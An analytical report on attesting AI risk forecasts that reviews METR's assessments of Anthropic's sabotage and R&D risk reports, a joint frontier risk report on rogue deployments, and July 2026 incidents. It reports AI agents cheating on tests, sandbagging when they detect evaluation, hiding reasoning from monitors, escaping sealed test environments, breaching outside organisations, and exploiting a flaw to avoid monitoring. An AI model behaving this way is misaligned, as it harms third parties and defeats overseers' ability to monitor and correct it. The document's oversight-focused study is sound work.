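Surveys are still useful, but a developer can choose which result to quote. It could quote 2116 to an insurer and 2047 to an investor, and both figures would be genuine. An attester would have to read the question as respondents saw it, and check whether the survey included other versions and what answers they received. If the developer had quoted only the most convenient version, the assumption would fail the actuaries' test for bias, even though it was based on the answers of thousands of experts.

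The answer options in a survey also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel on AI three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. Critics objected that even the slow scenario described AI with considerable abilities, which left no option for someone who expected less. The panellists also had to predict how the panel would later choose among the scenarios, which is slightly different from giving the probability of each. It is unclear how much a fourth, slower scenario would have changed the results. The institute could test this by offering it to half the panel, and an attester who had to rely on the figures would be entitled to request that test.

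In a later round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any source and then "directly caused by AI". Two forecasters who expect the same future could give different probabilities for the second question if only one of them thinks AI directly causes the deaths when terrorists release a virus they designed with a chatbot's help. A developer that used the panel's answer as an assumption would have to say which interpretation it was using.

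### Breaking a harm into steps

A single probability of catastrophe gives an attester very little to examine. Engineers address this with *probabilistic risk assessment*, developed mainly for nuclear power. They list the events that would have to happen to cause an accident, estimate the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiply these probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, applies the approach to AI. Assessors systematically examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace the paths from these to harm.

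Under the EU code (Samwald and colleagues), developers similarly write scenarios for each serious risk, model them, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. But they can express the result as a word such as "moderate", which an attester could hardly confirm or dispute.

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that in 2027 someone will use the invented developer's model to shut down a hospital network for more than a week. The figures below are made up.

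| Step | Figure | What an attester could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the motive and basic skill | 10 | Police and intelligence reports |
| Chance that a group tries it with this model | 20% | Misuse the developer has detected |
| Chance that the group gets past the safeguards | 25% | Results from testers hired to break them |
| Chance that the attack then works | 10% | Tests on simulated networks |
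| Chance that the shutdown lasts over a week | 20% | Records of past shutdowns |

Multiplying these gives about a 1% chance for the year. An attester who doubted the result could identify which step was wrong, and the insurer could see which step was worth improving.

But small errors multiply too. If each of the four percentages were 1.5 times as high, the answer would be 5%. The steps may also depend on each other. A group clever enough to defeat the safeguards is probably better than average at attacking hospitals, and if its chance of success is 30% instead of 10%, the answer triples. If someone publishes a way past the safeguards, all ten groups can use it at once. There is too little data on losses to settle most of these figures, so the attester would mostly be checking the reasons for expert estimates.

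The fourth step also includes a capability forecast, because the chance that an attack works in late 2027 depends on how good the models are by then. An error in the doubling time would therefore carry over into the estimate of harm.

An attester of AI risk estimates could aim to give a useful opinion without replacing the numbers, as reviewers of a nuclear safety study did in 1978. That large American study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen and published in 1975, estimated the chances of serious reactor accidents. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, and thought the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Unlike an AI attester, Lewis's group could draw on decades of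 experience with pumps, valves and pipes, and could be fairly sure that the list of ways a reactor can fail included most of them.

### Assumptions that nobody can yet justify

The completeness of the list of assumptions is also one of the main concerns of *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that regulators who rely on tests of AI models should make developers state and defend each assumption that connects the test results to a claim of safety.

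Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind safety claims about existing AI models: the developer has thought of all the important ways its model could cause harm, the test tasks are a good guide to the real dangers, and the testers have drawn out the model's best performance, so that a low score reflects low ability. Claims about future models also assume that some warning ability will appear before the dangerous one, far enough ahead for the tests to catch it, and that the developer's forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers cannot at present justify many of these assumptions well. They propose that regulators halt development if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate.

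An attester cannot halt anything, but can still use the argument to decide what to sign. An unjustified assumption does less damage when the attester can say how wrong it would have to be for the forecast to fail. For example, the invented forecast assumes that testers have drawn out the model's best performance, and it fails if the true starting value is about 29.5 hours instead of 20. The attester can therefore ask whether the tests might have missed a third of the model's ability, and hire someone to try to beat the score. Limited assurance looks defensible if a skilled outsider with plenty of time gets only 22 hours, but the attester should refuse to give it if the outsider gets 28.

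Nobody can say how large a risk is if nobody has thought of it, so an attester can't estimate how far off a forecast would be if the developer had wrongly assumed that it had thought of every important danger. A forecast of a test score doesn't need that assumption, but an opinion that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe does. The attester should either disclaim such an opinion or restrict it to a named list of scenarios. An attester could accept the hospital estimate on those terms, because it is meant to cover only one kind of attack.

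One objection to restricting the opinion in this way is that attesters would sign narrow statements about well-understood risks, and readers would take the signatures as reassurance about AI in general. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal avoids this because a missing justification has consequences. Under a purely voluntary system, a developer that could not justify an assumption would ask for an attestation that left it out. In that case, the attester should at least list the omitted assumptions beside the opinion, in words the insurer will understand.

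Later work has done more to get assumptions declared than to get them justified. Under the EU code, signatories explain their assumptions about how people will use a model and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for its safety would no longer hold. Martino Lena still complained in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (November 2026) that developers do not have to disclose choices, such as what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing, as decisions they made. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Her complaint is somewhat too strong for companies that signed the code, because they must keep track of their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, but it is fair as far as the public is concerned.

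Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 verdict on the justifications mostly stands. Testers have better methods for drawing out a model's abilities, but the code's glossary now has to cover models that detect a test and deliberately underperform. Forecasters have gained a trend in time horizons that they lacked in 2024, but the best models have since become too capable for the tasks used to measure it. An attester in late 2026 can therefore say more than before about how a developer reached its forecast, but should usually still disclaim an opinion on whether tests would reveal a dangerous ability before it arrived.

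## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest existing practice to attesting an AI forecast. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose and why. Anthropic writes the report and is responsible for it. METR examines the argument with access to private material and publishes an opinion under its own name. No professional standard governs what METR has to check or how it words its opinion. Most of the claims it reviews are about existing models rather than future ones.

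METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025 and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in March 2026. Both concern *sabotage*, by which Anthropic means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting safety research or its successors' training data. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is about the danger that a model could take over research and development (R&D).

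| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim | The risk of catastrophe through sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D is very low |
| Length of review | Ten weeks | Three weeks | Seven weeks |
| Private material | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, answers to a checklist, calls with staff | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Supplementary document, survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, material from the March review |
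| Redactions | Justified on balance | Five, all reasonable, though Anthropic could have published part of one | None for METR to assess |
| Anthropic's power over the review | Could check it for confidential information | Could veto publication | Could veto publication |
| METR's opinion | Agrees, and finds the evidence sufficient | Agrees, but finds several supporting claims weak | Agrees, but finds the evidence inadequate |

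METR judges redactions by four criteria: what kind of material Anthropic removed, whether the stated reason is fair, whether the removal strikes a reasonable balance with the public's interest, and whether the missing passages affect any of METR's disagreements. This review is useful because readers can't see the removed text, but it covers only passages that Anthropic wrote and then cut. The report that METR reviewed in May relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had never included in full, and METR did not assess whether leaving them out was appropriate. In principle, a developer could avoid scrutiny of its redactions by keeping sensitive evidence out of the draft.

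The veto is less worrying because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

### A checklist and a correction

Anthropic wrote the 2025 report as practice for a similar argument that its safety policy would require once a model crossed a certain capability threshold. It knew of no other developer that had produced such an argument (Anthropic, 2025). The report's argument rested on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

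METR had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions that the review would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Such penalties may teach a model to leave those intentions out of its working, so that people who monitor it see nothing wrong. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. It looked again after METR asked for details, rather than because of a test, and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of the report.

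METR still had to take a good deal on trust. It arranged to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had increased computing power between models.

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic in thinking that Opus 4 might be capable of simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down. It thought this was unlikely to matter much in such a limited model, and agreed that "catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low" (METR, 2025). Anthropic had claimed that the risk was *very* low, and METR also used that wording elsewhere in the review. An insurer might care about the difference between "low" and "very low", but neither organisation defined it with a number.

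### Several safeguards, one of them doubtful

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on four claims. It said that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals, and that its tests had found no evidence of such goals. It also said that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and that limits on the model's secret reasoning and long-term planning would make it hard for the model to do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards.

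METR had two major objections. The first was that Anthropic had not investigated in enough depth whether the model might recognise tests and behave well because of it. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way both times. The second was that Anthropic offered little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably.

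METR marked the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals as "uncertain" but agreed with the overall conclusion. An accountant in that position would have had to disclaim the whole opinion, but Anthropic's argument, unlike the invented forecast, did not depend on a single assumption. It rested on four claims, and a catastrophe would normally require more than one of them to fail. METR could therefore doubt one claim and still accept the conclusion, provided the claims would not all fail for the same reason. That condition was only partly met, because METR found that Anthropic's case on three of its eight routes to sabotage depended on the same tests that METR doubted.

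### The survey behind the May report

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company's February 2026 report on automated R&D relied mainly on the same survey of 16 staff. According to the report, none of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

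METR examined how Anthropic arrived at its count of zero. Three people had first answered that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, though it had no evidence of strong pressure in this case. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

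The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same if every respondent had believed the chance was 40%. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting respondents write in any percentage.

The survey's wording also favoured a reassuring answer. Anthropic's title for the survey named the threshold it was meant to rule in or out, and the heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge such things well even with neutral wording, because its own trials had shown that programmers estimate AI's effect on their work poorly. It treated the small sample as a minor problem, but if 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, up to about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree, at 95% confidence.

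METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it recorded "uncertain" on whether the first claim supported the second. Anthropic had assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. It had also assumed that only full automation mattered. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

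METR (2026) agreed that the risk is very low but said the evidence in the developer's report is "inadequate to establish this". It agreed because of other evidence, mainly its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that anyone had automated an important field with the model. If METR had relied only on the developer's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

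METR also published an updated review that took account of Anthropic's plans to fix the miscounted answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR dropped its complaints on those two points but kept its verdict.

### Agreeing with a conclusion and endorsing its support

METR accepted the conclusion but found little support for it in Anthropic's main evidence. An accountant would have found that position awkward to express. If Anthropic had refused to change the report, the closest match would have been an adverse opinion. More likely, the accountant would have asked Anthropic to add the missing evidence and then signed the revised report.

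An actuary might have approved the report as it stood, because actuaries apply a lower standard to assumptions that someone else chose, and METR's own evidence roughly met that standard. The same review could therefore pass under one profession's rules and fail under another's, so anyone who designs an AI attestation has to decide what the signer is attesting to.

In his Medicare opinion, Richard Foster approved the trustees' figures as a projection but did not believe they described the future. METR did the reverse with Anthropic's report, believing the conclusion but not approving the case for it. Both opinions were honest, and a user who heard only half of either would have been misled.

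The support for a conclusion matters even when the conclusion is correct, because Anthropic will use its methods again. If it gave the same survey to 16 people about a much stronger model, and again nobody said that the model could replace a researcher, METR's criticisms of the survey would still apply, but its agreement about Opus 4.6 would be no reason to trust the new result.

The difference is larger still for forecasts. METR could make up for the weak survey by looking at what had happened since Anthropic released Opus 4.6. An attester of the invented forecast would have no record of public use to consult, because the model would not exist yet, and so would have much less to fall back on if the developer's support were as weak as the survey.

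METR rates the evidence, the reasoning and its own agreement separately, a practice worth copying. Its severity labels are less helpful because it reserves "critical" for problems that would make it significantly disagree with the conclusion. Outside evidence can therefore lower a flaw from "critical" to "significant" without the developer improving anything. METR said it would have rated some of the May problems critical if it had lacked such evidence and Anthropic had not supplied enough of its own. A reader who looked only at the ratings would not learn how poorly the report itself supported its conclusion.

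### How long an opinion lasts

In March, METR (2026) said that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities coming to light. By May, the model had been in public use for months, and METR relied more heavily on that record.

A month of public use without incident can help rule out some capabilities, such as being able to run a research laboratory, because somebody would probably have noticed with so many people trying the model on so many tasks. It is poor evidence about rare disasters, since a model with a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe would still get through its first month without one about 99 times in 100. Public use also reveals little about what a model might do inside Anthropic, where it has different opportunities for sabotage.

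This evidence also builds up as the model it concerns becomes less important. METR's opinion was firmer by May, but it covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It explicitly did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model that was by then the greater concern.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic claimed that its assessment would hold for future models within a stated scope, and METR agreed. This is closer to an attested forecast than anything in the two later reviews, but it also shows how quickly such a statement can become outdated. The case rested partly on Opus 4 being unreliable beyond tens of minutes of work. About three months after METR's review, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The argument about Opus 4 could not reasonably be extended to this model, and Anthropic wrote a new report.

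The new report also listed conditions under which its conclusions would extend to other models. METR asked Anthropic to restore a condition from 2025 that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more chances to sabotage that developer's research. Like the specimen's early-expiry clause, this kind of condition works only if someone keeps checking it.

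### Four developers at once

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote its own assessment instead of reviewing a developer's argument. The report covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with private information about how it used and monitored the models. METR prepared a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what could be made public, and then published a joint report.

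METR asked whether agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them. It forecast that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase substantially in the coming months.

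METR openly acknowledged that the pilot had limits as a way of holding companies accountable. No company could veto the joint report, but until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without any public notice. Readers therefore cannot tell whether other companies started and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions explicitly only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Investors would be alarmed if a financial auditor admitted this, although METR's openness about the practice makes METR easier to trust.

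METR wrote the joint report itself, so the report is a rival assessment and not an attestation. The reviews can only be as broad as the documents they examine. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for this weakness, in which an auditor correctly clears a company's best-known system while the company runs a riskier one elsewhere. METR made that mistake less likely in the joint report by asking for the strongest internal models.

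### The July incidents as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' real systems. METR investigated the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and by October was also investigating Anthropic's, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

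These incidents do not refute METR's opinions on Anthropic's reports, because none was a catastrophe and they involved different models. The Claude models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), while METR had given opinions on Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6. In its August investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR found that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to figure out how the test was scored, which is closer to the cheating METR had already seen than to patient sabotage.

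The breaches weaken the argument that months without reported incidents are evidence of low risk. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests involved went back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose the breaches until 30 July. METR had sent Anthropic its finished May review on 27 April. At least for newer models, no incidents were reported that spring partly because nobody had found them yet. In October 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and share the records with reviewers, so that a claim to have found none would be stronger evidence. An attester should ask for those records and for the date when someone last searched them.

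The incidents also make METR's suspicion in March that Anthropic's tests were missing some misbehaviour look well founded. Anthropic had claimed that any model trained by its current methods in the near future was unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals, and Opus 4.7 may have been such a model. A breach during a badly configured test does not show that a model has such goals, but it does show that a model can do real damage without them. A reader who took Anthropic's claim to mean that these models were unlikely to break into other people's computers would therefore have been wrong.

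The attack was more consistent with METR's Frontier Risk Report, which warned that agents would become harder to contain. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the attack. The agents acted together without permission, and OpenAI's safeguards failed to prevent it. They were not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the test and knew that they were running. However, this is one event at one company, and METR had not given a probability that could now be scored.

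### Later reviews and other reviewers

METR later reviewed Anthropic's models as of July 2026, as mentioned earlier. METR and Redwood Research also each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine how it monitors its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, which made this review less transparent about redactions than the Anthropic reviews.

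A group called MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's finding about chemical and biological weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) concerns whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for this in May, with an earlier model. The group urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outsiders, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. As with the staff survey, the reviewers were more concerned about whether the methods were keeping up with the models than about the conclusion.

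### When Anthropic has to accept a review

Anthropic's use of these reviews has been mostly voluntary. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, states an aim of having credible, independent outsiders review its risk reports. A firmer duty applies only if a model is "highly capable". Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

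This system had a further condition when Anthropic introduced it in February. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, an outside review was mandatory only if both the model was highly capable and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. GovAI called the capability condition a very high bar.

A model may soon reach the threshold. In the autumn, METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI. This does not settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, because METR measured only well-defined tasks and the policy counts AI capabilities overall. But the result is close enough to the threshold that it matters that Anthropic decides, under the policy, whether a model has crossed it.

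The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, offers a second route to outside review. In April Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report and thought it should at least do so next time. A request from the Trust would be closer to the legal duty that made Foster give his opinion, because Anthropic's managers could not avoid it by staying silent.

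METR's position has improved too. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, and its team of six has employee-like access. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. It can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

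### How much assurance the reviews provide

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three ways to check a company's own work in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). *Replication* means running the developer's tests again, *methodology review* means judging whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, and *holistic review* means following the argument from the evidence to the conclusion. METR's reviews were mainly holistic and involved almost no replication. Its criticism of the staff survey is an example of methodology review.

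That omission had a visible effect in March. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes. An outsider might have found the problems by repeating a sample of the experiments.

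Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. The feasibility assessments below date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can do | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test one system from outside and see some private information about it | Yes |
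| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Study key systems in more depth, read unredacted safety arguments and computing records, interview staff across the company, and repeat some of its tests | By early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Have full access to all models, monitor the company continuously, and look into anything of concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Understand the systems, hardware and management well enough to detect active deception | Not yet |

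By this scale, all three METR reviews are at AAL-1. The October 2025 review comes closest to AAL-2 because METR read the unredacted argument over ten weeks and began to interview staff. But METR completed only one independent interview and did not repeat Anthropic's tests. The March review lasted three weeks. In May, METR saw only summaries of the conversations that had changed the survey's result. The Frontier Risk Report falls between the two levels because it covered whole companies and their best internal models but took its main evidence from a single month.

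Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at the two lower levels can find honest errors but are less likely to uncover deliberate deception. For example, METR's best catch in 2025 depended on Anthropic investigating when METR asked about training pressure, then correcting its earlier answer. A dishonest developer could have repeated the first answer, and METR would have had little chance of knowing.

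METR's new arrangement at Anthropic could reach AAL-2 if it lasts, though by late November it was only about six weeks old. It cannot reach AAL-3 while Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture. For a forecast, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An attester at AAL-1 could test the invented developer's best model and check the 20-hour starting value, but would need AAL-2 to see the records of computing power that help show whether the doubling time will hold.

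## The data an attester would need

Full access to a developer's records would give an attester only part of the evidence it needs. Some of that evidence is available only from the developer, such as the plans for its next model, but other evidence doesn't exist anywhere. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often it does. The European duty to forecast dates only from 2025, so developers have hardly any forecasts that can already be checked against outcomes. Lack of access is the main obstacle to checking the invented forecast of a time horizon, but all three shortages affect an estimate of harm, such as the 1% chance of a hospital shutdown.

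### Catastrophes that have not happened

A record with no catastrophes limits how large the risk can plausibly be. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that none happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

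One trial here is a *model-year*, meaning one AI model in use for one year. Two hundred model-years without a catastrophe support only the claim that the risk is below 1.5% per model per year. A developer that claimed a risk of 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, which would take 600 years with 50 models in use at a time.

Even the 1.5% bound is too low, because model-years are not independent. Suppose the 200 model-years came from five developers that each ran ten models for four years. One developer's models share training methods and safeguards, so they may all have the same flaw. If a developer's ten models would always fail together, the record would contain only 20 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 14%. The right bound is presumably somewhere in between. Insurers worry about the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026),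 a plan for insuring AI agents, names the handful of leading model providers as a possible single point of failure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independence among six criteria for an insurable risk, because an insurer can rely on averages only if its losses don't all come at once.

Model-years also differ from one another. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon more than 100 times as long as GPT-4o's, so a year without incidents from GPT-4o is very weak evidence about Opus 4.6. Counting model-years also gives a model used by a few researchers the same weight as one with millions of users. An attester could count only models similar to the one in question, but then *n* would be tiny.

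### Smaller incidents and near misses

If large disasters are missing from the record, data on small ones might help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what data a model of AI risk could use. They concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control.

Databases of AI incidents already exist, but workshop participants worried that developers publicise good results and leave out failures. Sources also differ widely on how much damage an incident caused. Many records show that an attack happened without showing what the AI contributed, and the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities leave out AI's role even when other sources confirm it. AI's contribution will become harder to measure as AI spreads, because researchers need to compare attacks that used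 AI with attacks that didn't, and the latter will become harder to identify. An attester who saw hospital attacks double in 2027 might not be able to tell how much of the increase AI caused.

In older fields, modellers can check their predictions against outcomes, for example by comparing a flood model with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, and that near misses, which might have been used instead, are poorly documented. Waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose, since the models are supposed to help prevent them. The EU code of practice requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on the best available method.

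The workshop's most practical suggestion is to test parts of a risk model separately. Developers already run *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model's help. To test part of the hospital estimate, researchers could give novice hackers the AI model and a simulated hospital network, then compare their success rate with the assumed 10%. This would provide evidence about one of the five figures, but not about the number of groups that have a motive.

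Another suggestion is *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how much the result changes when one input changes. If an input barely affects the result, an error in it matters less. In the hospital estimate, though, doubling any of the figures doubles the answer, so an error in any of them matters. Checking which figures depend on each other also gets harder quickly as figures are added, since five figures form ten pairs and ten form 45. Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent.

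An attester also has to check how a developer uses the total. A model that covers only some of the ways to cause harm tends to give a lower bound on the overall risk, so it can help an insurer compare safeguards but can't support a claim that the overall risk is small.

### Forecasts that have come due

A forecaster's past record is another possible reason to trust its forecasts. If a developer gives each of many harmful events a 10% probability, but such events happen 20% of the time, an attester would need about 70 resolved forecasts to have a good chance of noticing the error.

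With *n* independent forecasts, a true rate of 10% produces 0.1*n* events on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × *n*), or 0.3√*n*. A true rate of 20% produces 0.2*n* events, with a standard deviation of 0.4√*n*. The attester picks a number of events above which to object, and wants that number to satisfy two conditions:

- If the developer is right, the attester should wrongly object no more than 5% of the time. The cut-off must therefore be 1.645 standard deviations above 0.1*n*.
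- If the true rate is 20%, the attester should notice 80% of the time. The cut-off must therefore be 0.84 standard deviations below 0.2*n*.

Both conditions hold when the gap between the averages, 0.1*n*, equals 1.645 × 0.3√*n* + 0.84 × 0.4√*n*, which is about 0.83√*n*. With this bell-curve approximation, √*n* is about 8.3 and *n* is about 69. An exact calculation for 70 forecasts, with an objection at 12 or more events, gives a 77% chance of noticing, so a few more than 70 would be better.

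Rarer events require many more forecasts. An attester would need roughly 800 forecasts to tell a 1% probability from a 2% one, and roughly 8,000 to tell 0.1% from 0.2%. Probabilities this low are the ones that matter most for catastrophes.

An attester needs a still larger sample of AI forecasts, because their errors tend to be correlated. If forecasts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the sample must be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, or nearly 200 forecasts instead of 70.

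The evidence would also arrive slowly. If the invented developer issued a new fifteen-month forecast every quarter, the seventieth would come due eighteen and a half years after the first was issued. Consecutive forecasts would also be strongly correlated, because they would share twelve of their fifteen months. Pooling several developers' forecasts would be faster, but it would show the attester the industry's record rather than the client's. Forecasts for next month come due quickly, but someone who predicts next month's test scores well may be poor at predicting the year after next. Forecasts for 2040 can't be scored until it is too late to use them.

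In the meantime, attesters might rely on people with good records in other subjects. Some of the workshop's participants thought generalist forecasters could match specialists on certain questions, but it is unclear whether they can judge, for example, how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Others were interested in using language models as simulated experts, since real ones are scarce and expensive. A simulated panel could produce thousands of estimates in an afternoon, but it would not provide any more outcomes to check them against. Jackson and colleagues also note that it is circular to have AI systems estimate the dangers of AI systems.

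### What only developers know

Developers could do more about the third shortage, because they already hold the evidence.

| Held by the developer | What an attester could check with it | Limits of public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans and chip orders | Whether the trend is likely to stay steady | Outsiders usually learn about a model when it is nearly ready |
| Test results for unreleased models | The starting value | The best internal model may be well ahead of the best public one |
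| Records of how much AI speeds up research | Whether the doubling time will shorten | Published figures are hard to verify |
| Near misses, such as an agent that a monitor stopped in time | Estimates of accidental harm | The press mostly hears about failures that affect other people |
| Logs of attempted misuse | How often people try to cause harm | Police see only the attempts that somebody reports |

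Disclosure laws now cover some of the data an attester would need. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the assessments, along with their plans for reducing the risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

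These duties cover harm and safeguards, so a developer's chip orders and its private estimate of next year's time horizon appear to fall outside them. A near miss would presumably be covered only if it were serious enough to count as a critical safety incident. In Europe the AI Office can demand documents, but an attester working for an insurer cannot, and would need the developer's consent.

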